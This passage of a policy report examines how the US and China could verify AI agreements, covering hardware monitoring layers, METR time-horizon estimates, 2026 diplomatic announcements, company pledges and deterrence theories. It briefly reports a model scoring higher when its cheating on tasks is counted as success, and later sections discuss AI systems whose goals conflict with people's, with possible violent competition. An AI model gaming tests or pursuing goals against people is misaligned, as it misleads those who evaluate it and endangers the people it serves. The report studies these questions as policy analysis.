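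Inspectors also could not confirm that a state had deleted a model. A missile destroyed under the INF Treaty was gone, but anyone with access to a model can copy it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a portable drive, and ordinary training already creates many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A trained model can run on a cluster of only a few chips, so inspectors who arrived after training would have to watch far more places than inspectors who arrived before it.

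Research is even harder to inspect. Inspectors could interview scientists regularly. Few people can advance frontier AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. That safeguard would weaken if AI systems took over much of the research.

### Hardware mechanisms

Mechanisms built into or attached to a data centre's chips could show whether the centre was training a new model or only running existing ones, which a visitor could not tell by looking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

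Several layers are useful because each can catch what another misses. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of detecting a breach, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time. But a secret data centre would have no monitoring devices attached, which would leave four layers and raise the chance of missing the breach to about 6%. If it also used smuggled chips without the built-in features, that chance would be 12.5%.

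Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. A year later, Barnett wrote that they still needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and had to withstand attacks by a state. One of his proposals is a chip that works only if it can prove its location. Governments could require this in the next generation of chips, but it would not help them find chips already in use.

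Doubt about the devices could do as much damage as actual tampering. In the earlier example, a follower that put the chance of a secret programme at 40% was reassured by inspectors who would detect one 80% of the time. If the follower thought the leader had an even chance of fooling the inspectors, it would expect them to detect a programme only 40% of the time. A clean report would then lower its estimate only to about 29%, which is still above the 25% at which attacking became its better choice.

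### Model evaluations

A follower wants to know what the leader's systems can do, and testing a model comes closest to answering that. Developers and outside testers routinely run such tests, but even a cooperative test can leave a very wide range of possible answers.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half its attempts. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. METR did not consider the figures robust. A month earlier, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had warned that its tasks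 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold difference represents about a year and a half of progress, more than twice the seven-month American lead that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes. The comparison is rough, but the choice of scoring rule could change a model's measured time horizon by more than the gap negotiators would be trying to measure.

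Either rule can be defended. A model that exploits a loophole in a test has not shown that it can do the job, but the ability to find loopholes is useful in a cyberattack. A follower that feared such attacks might go by the high figure, while a leader that wanted to seem harmless would quote the low one. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to turn a score into a level of risk or write a limit into a treaty.

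Outsiders know even less about how much AI is speeding up AI research, although the expectation of a growing lead depends heavily on that speedup. The laboratories measure it themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two measures are too different to compare, and a foreign government can't work out from either how fast the American lead is growing.

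The American government may not know what its own developers have built. Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and that they protect whistleblowers and consider resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Without such measures, he warns, a developer could train and release a very dangerous model before officials knew it existed. A government in that position could not give a rival reliable information about its own country's strength, even if it wanted to.

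### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China held the first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After the visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

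The Chinese and American texts are very similar. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides agree to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), describes the dialogue in nearly the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers.

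Neither text defines "incident". Stan reports that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI system broke into Chinese networks during a test, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered one would say the same thing, so Beijing would have reason to doubt the explanation. It would be more convincing if it arrived before China noticed the intrusion or included records that Chinese experts could check. The channel therefore helps with hidden information only if the two governments agree on what a report must contain.

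The White House also made clear that it wanted the dialogue to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

### What the November meeting produced

The next exchange was due when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them would have been useful, because two governments that scored cheating differently could draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

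News reports after the summit described agreements between the leaders but no exchange of testing methods. One agreement was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on American television and added that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

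VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. They would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

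Outsiders would find such a promise very hard to verify, because satellites and chip counts cannot show whether an officer weighed a decision or approved a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on such recommendations if the limits were unclear. He also said that the Chinese military wanted to use AI to act faster than its opponents, which would give it a reason to relax human control in a crisis. But both governments have their own reasons to stay in control of their forces, so they may keep much of this promise without enforcement.

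On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

| What the governments announced | Does it share information? | Does it bind future conduct? | Where it appears |
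|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Yes, views on risks and benefits | No | Both governments' texts |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, if each side uses it | Neither text sets out a duty to report | Both governments' texts |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, not limited to AI | Yes, once they conclude it | Its terms are not yet public | The Chinese text |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No | Yes, in words | Bessent's remarks |
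| Joint guardrails | Unknown | Possibly, once they agree on the content | Trump's remarks |

Only the last two could restrict what either state does with AI, and neither government has published terms for them. None of the five would clearly limit how powerful either side's systems become. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect competition, and argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

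In Powell's terms, the United States has promised nothing about the size of the coming power shift and is trying to keep the advantage that could cause it. American officials can reply that a Chinese lead would create the same problem with China as the rising side, which may be true but does not give China a reason to trust a stronger United States.

The chip rules could also make later verification harder. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can buy under licence, and China is developing its own. Counting chips is easy partly because so few factories make them, and a separate Chinese supply chain would give inspectors more factories to monitor. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Barnett favours export controls on chipmaking equipment because they help keep production concentrated.

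Trump has also announced that he wants to penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States, according to WGCU. This conflicts with Patell and Guest's suggestion, described earlier, that the United States could make its restraint credible by housing chips in a country it does not control.

### What the developers promised

American AI companies made promises of their own in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same, according to ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion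 to slow pace of AI development...*

Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators is a promise to share information. Outside testers have examined some models before release, but evaluators working inside a company might also see systems that it uses only internally. Admitting them does not oblige the company to stop if they find something alarming. Anthropic could make this promise alone because keeping it gives competitors little advantage. Coordinating the pace of progress would require other companies to slow down too.

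On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The auditor would produce information, while the controls and the committee are meant to shape conduct. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). A signatory that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

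Anthropic had earlier withdrawn a promise that bound its future conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026).

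Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements on its own.

This is how a player in a trust dilemma reasons, holding back only if others do. The original pledge committed Anthropic to holding back regardless of what its competitors did. Its new position is closer to that of the leader in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which can be careful when it knows its rival is far behind.

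The argument may be sound, but it also reveals a weakness in the original promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and pressure from them was the most likely reason it would want to break the pledge. Because the company wrote the policy, it could change it. An outside observer could have verified every safeguard in the policy without learning whether Anthropic would keep its commitment to pause.

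### What company pledges reveal about states

Anthropic abandoned its unilateral promise to stop when keeping it became too burdensome. Governments would not necessarily abandon an agreement in the same way, because a treaty would require both sides to stop and could let inspectors check that they had. The START limits lasted for years on that basis.

Companies also have an advantage over states, because a government can pass a law that makes every developer in its country slow down and punish those that do not. If the United States did so, Anthropic would have less reason to fear that a more reckless American competitor would overtake it, though it might still fear Chinese ones. No authority could impose the same rule on Washington and Beijing. Even if a voluntary accord among companies failed, a law might therefore succeed, but its success would not show that states could slow down without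 one.

The stakes also differ between companies and states. A company that loses a race loses revenue and influence, and may go out of business, but it need not fear that the winner will attack it. A state might fear for its survival, which could make it more willing to accept an intrusive agreement or less willing to trust one.

Company pledges also do not bind the governments of the countries where the companies operate. A president who wanted a military advantage could ask an AI company to continue its work or turn to a competitor that had made no promise. All six companies that signed the accord are American, so the accord provides no evidence about Chinese developers. Chinese officials who read Amodei's call to slow down could also read his earlier remarks on military superiority.

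If outside evaluators embedded in a leading laboratory can test its unreleased systems and report on them without revealing its methods, states negotiating inspections would have a working example to copy. This would be easier than inspection under a treaty, because the company chooses to admit the evaluators, and they do not work for a rival government that could use what they learned in a war.

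## Which obstacle specialists think matters more for AI

Most of the measures Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 would share information, and none clearly limits how powerful either side's AI systems become. Specialists disagree about how much that omission matters. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several competing views in essays for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of Pennsylvania. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks, though their definitions differ.

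### The danger of not knowing

Kreps comes closest to putting hidden information first. She thinks the long period before AGI is the dangerous one, when governments are unsure what their rivals have built, what they intend and what would provoke them. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore argues that moving quickly could be safer, provided rivals can watch.

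She also expects AGI itself to make relations more stable. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. If rivals tested their plans on separate systems that followed common rules, their forecasts might converge even if they did not trust each other.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow each other's progress through test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Much of her argument depends on governments being able to see this progress. She accepts that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may fall behind, and that a government hoping for a temporary edge has reason to hide its work. Speed doesn't change that incentive, so states would still have to agree on openness first.

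Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners. Outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The leading developers' policies also allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Cold War governments had years to work out doctrines and build trust between their armed forces, while the balance in AI can change within weeks or months.

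Another objection comes from the commitment models. In the running example, the follower fights if the leader's rise in strength takes one period, but a deal is possible if it takes three. Faster arrival of advanced AI could therefore leave a leader too little time to compensate its rival. The early Cold War does not settle the question either, because both sides were uncertain while the Soviet Union's acquisition of nuclear weapons was shifting power.

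### What leaders believe about AI

Mueller, like Patell and Guest, argues that the risk of preventive action depends on what leaders expect from AI, whether or not they are right. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

This differs from a hidden-information problem, because both governments could share a false belief without either hiding anything. Inspectors could count every chip and still not correct a mistaken belief about what the next system will do. Mueller also thinks major wars usually begin when clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. If so, hidden information and the inability to commit may both explain less than they do in the models.

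He also doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results and use them more effectively. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, but spying would be very useful. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system that a private laboratory had built. Waiting to copy works only if a country that arrives second can still catch up, which people who put commitment first deny.

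### Promises from a state that could dominate

Governments already learn a good deal about each other's data centres and laboratories from satellites and spies, though less about the methods used there. They have no comparable assurance that a state would keep its promises after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because no group of countries could then punish it for breaking a treaty. This is the main reason to think that the commitment problem is the larger obstacle. A government might accept a rival's superintelligence, and even welcome a share of the benefits, if it could be sure that the rival would never use it to dominate others.

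Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also argue, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, to make a lead overwhelming. American and Chinese systems may be only months apart today, but the first country to automate its research might leave the other far behind.

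Hendrycks and Khoja think no promise would reassure a rival, so they favour threats instead. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Each state would make clear that it would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to protect, and security at most laboratories is lax. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat deters the investment that would shift power, so nobody has to trust what a stronger state would do later.

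*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the deterrence argument into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore acts to prevent this, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Each step could fail separately. Mueller describes China as content to follow closely behind, which challenges the second step. The third depends on how resolved the United States thinks China is, and China's resolve is hidden information.

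Two critiques concern what states can observe and what would trigger an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better methods. A government might attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for a cloud computing service, mistaking this for a secret project. It might also overlook a new method and act too late. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, which AI development lacks.

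Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They also argue that a threat can deter even if the line that triggers it is vague. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying what would qualify, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, and they want inspections to make the threats more precise.

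Their answer about vague lines is stronger than their answer about visibility. A race without their plan would be dangerous, but that does not show that the plan would direct sabotage at the right targets. They liken the plan to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that action left inspectors knowing less than before.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit on the shift

Fearon, who described the two obstacles thirty years earlier, argues in the same collection that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however advanced the attacker's army. AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces in one strike or block almost every weapon sent in reply.

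Fearon thinks a disarming strike and a complete defense against nuclear weapons are both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads and destroy them all in time. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or put weapons in places the attacker did not expect. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat these measures, but he considers that fanciful.

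North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Yet its nuclear forces make an invasion very dangerous, and it has kept its weapons programme despite the enormous American advantage. Fearon concludes that even very rapid growth driven by AI would not give a country a meaningful military advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

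This weakens the commitment problem because the leader gains less from becoming stronger and the follower has more to lose by fighting. In the running example, where conflict destroys a tenth of the value, a deal becomes possible if both sides instead expect it to destroy more than about 18%. If any use of force might escalate into a nuclear war that destroyed nine-tenths of the value, an escalation risk just above 10% would make a deal possible, even though the leader still could not bind itself to keep its promises.

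That conclusion depends on the leader still fearing retaliation after it has gained its advantage. If the leader could later take everything without loss, the follower would do better to fight now unless it expected conflict to destroy more than 80% of the value, which would require an escalation risk of nearly 88%. So the same follower might accept a deal in Fearon's scenario but attack if AI had made nuclear retaliation useless.

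*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a world of that kind. It assumes that the first state to develop AGI it can control would dominate its rival completely, with no credible threat of retaliation. The prospect of greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive in a nuclear standoff, but in this model it does not make a state any slower to deploy an unsafe AI system. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, likewise argues that states would race despite knowing the danger, because each fears losing more than it fears the danger. Neither source establishes that retaliation would fail, which is the point Fearon disputes.

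*Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI could help intelligence agencies locate warheads and missile submarines, and that autonomous weapons could attack command centres very quickly. Fearon expects defenders to respond by hiding and moving their forces, but he accepts that current forces may become more vulnerable before they do. His case is therefore stronger for the long run than for a sudden breakthrough that leaves a rival little time to adapt.

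### What nuclear deterrence leaves unsettled

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than they protect its other interests. Fearon thinks the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to defend. He also worries that AI-guided missiles could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

A leader could also apply economic pressure. If AI made its economy far larger, it could demand better terms on trade or charge more for access to its systems, and the follower could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a tariff. Fearon's argument limits coercion only on matters important enough to the target. On smaller matters, the follower might still expect each bargain to be worse than the last, as in Powell's model, and use sanctions or sabotage while they could still make a difference.

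Sabotage is harder to deter than invasion. Mueller points out that an attack small or subtle enough might not provoke a nuclear response, and that a state may not fear punishment if it thinks nobody can trace the attack. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not work either, since a country that is losing the race might accept that exchange. If an attack carried only a 2% risk of the nuclear war in the example, it would destroy less than 12% of the value on average, so the follower would still attack, assuming sabotage could stop the leader permanently.

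A state might also wrongly believe that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely but sees a greater risk in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will strike first. An arms build-up that restored states' confidence in their ability to retaliate could create new dangers.

Nuclear vulnerability also makes hidden resolve more important. Fearon compares wars without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The outcome of a nuclear crisis therefore depends heavily on how much each government cares, which inspectors cannot measure. If Fearon is right, the commitment problem becomes less dangerous, but this information problem remains.

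### When inspectors cannot tell civilian from military AI

Vaynman and Volpe think the main barrier is inspection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and military systems look like civilian ones. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft. To tell military AI from civilian AI, however, inspectors would need to examine algorithms, training data and how a government uses its systems, which would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

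Some specialists think the transparency–security trade-off is severe for AI, and they expect AI to spread it to other weapons. For example, an uncrewed cargo ship could carry missiles and still look like an ordinary commercial vessel.

One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, through digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. The precedent is long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s, governments had moved missiles into underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. The proposal's proponents expect companies to join in order to keep their customers, as the American chemical industry did when it faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons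 Convention.

The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would not restrict how powerful AI became. They say it could fail if the first state to reach AGI gained a large enough advantage to eliminate its rivals, or if a state could keep a secret lead for long. They assume that the leading countries will reach major milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. They therefore set aside the power shift that Hendrycks and Khoja fear most.

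A limit on training runs avoids part of the difficulty because it can apply to both civilian and military systems. Brundage agrees that outside observation alone probably cannot show how a data centre is using its chips. But chips can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could ask developers to account for most of their computing and try to reduce the unexplained remainder. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states would accept some exposure of secrets because an agreement on superintelligence would be so valuable. This again assumes that they would not rather win the race.

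### Bargaining with AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can plan around our reactions and are roughly as powerful as we are. The model would not apply to a vastly stronger system, because it could win with few losses and would have no reason to bargain.

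Goldstein thinks both obstacles would be especially severe. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The systems would also keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, so neither side could trust today's terms to last. He adds that enemies often limit wars by sparing things both sides have, such as cities and civilians. AI systems might have neither, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

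His remedies include better measurement, caps on capabilities and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also expect conflicting goals to put people and human-level AI into strategic competition that could turn violent, and they propose legal rights for AI as a way to protect people. Unlike most declining states, people can for now decide how quickly the other side grows, but this helps only if governments and companies can agree to use that control.

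### The facts in dispute

The specialists agree on more of the theory than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about what AI will do and how soon.

| Position | What has to be true | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps: ambiguity is the main danger | Rivals can watch each other's progress, and its arrival makes intentions clearer | Developers hide their best systems for long periods, or a well-understood lead causes a crisis |
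| Mueller: beliefs drive attacks | Leaders act on expectations that inspection may not correct | Governments revise their fears after seeing shared test results |
| Hendrycks and Khoja: promises cannot reassure | Automated research turns a short lead into dominance, and rivals can see it and stop it | Rivals keep pace with a country that has automated most of its research, or developers learn to hide large projects |
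| Fearon: nuclear vulnerability survives | States can always protect enough weapons to retaliate | AI reliably locates submarines and mobile launchers despite countermeasures |
| Vaynman and Volpe: inspection exposes too much | Inspectors cannot check AI without learning military or commercial secrets | A trial confirms a limit on training without revealing the model or the method |

How soon advanced AI arrives matters to several of these positions. Kreps allows 15 to 30 years, Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Vaynman and Volpe expect it around the early to middle 2030s. In 2025 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The companies' September 2026 reports of increasingly automated research fit the shorter estimates better, although the companies measured this themselves.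 A shorter wait would shorten the period of ambiguity that worries Kreps, but also leave a leader less time to reassure or compensate a rival.

Automated research might still not produce a decisive lead. Fearon points out that a state with a good weapon design still has to build factories, train forces and make thousands of practical decisions. Evidence that companies can speed up their own research therefore supports only part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. The evidence would be stronger if a leader kept widening its advantage over a rival with similar access to chips, and then turned that advantage into military capabilities the rival could not match.

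Some of the most important evidence may never become public. A state that learned to track every enemy submarine would have good reason to keep this secret. Other governments would then have to judge whether nuclear deterrence still worked, without the best evidence that it did not.
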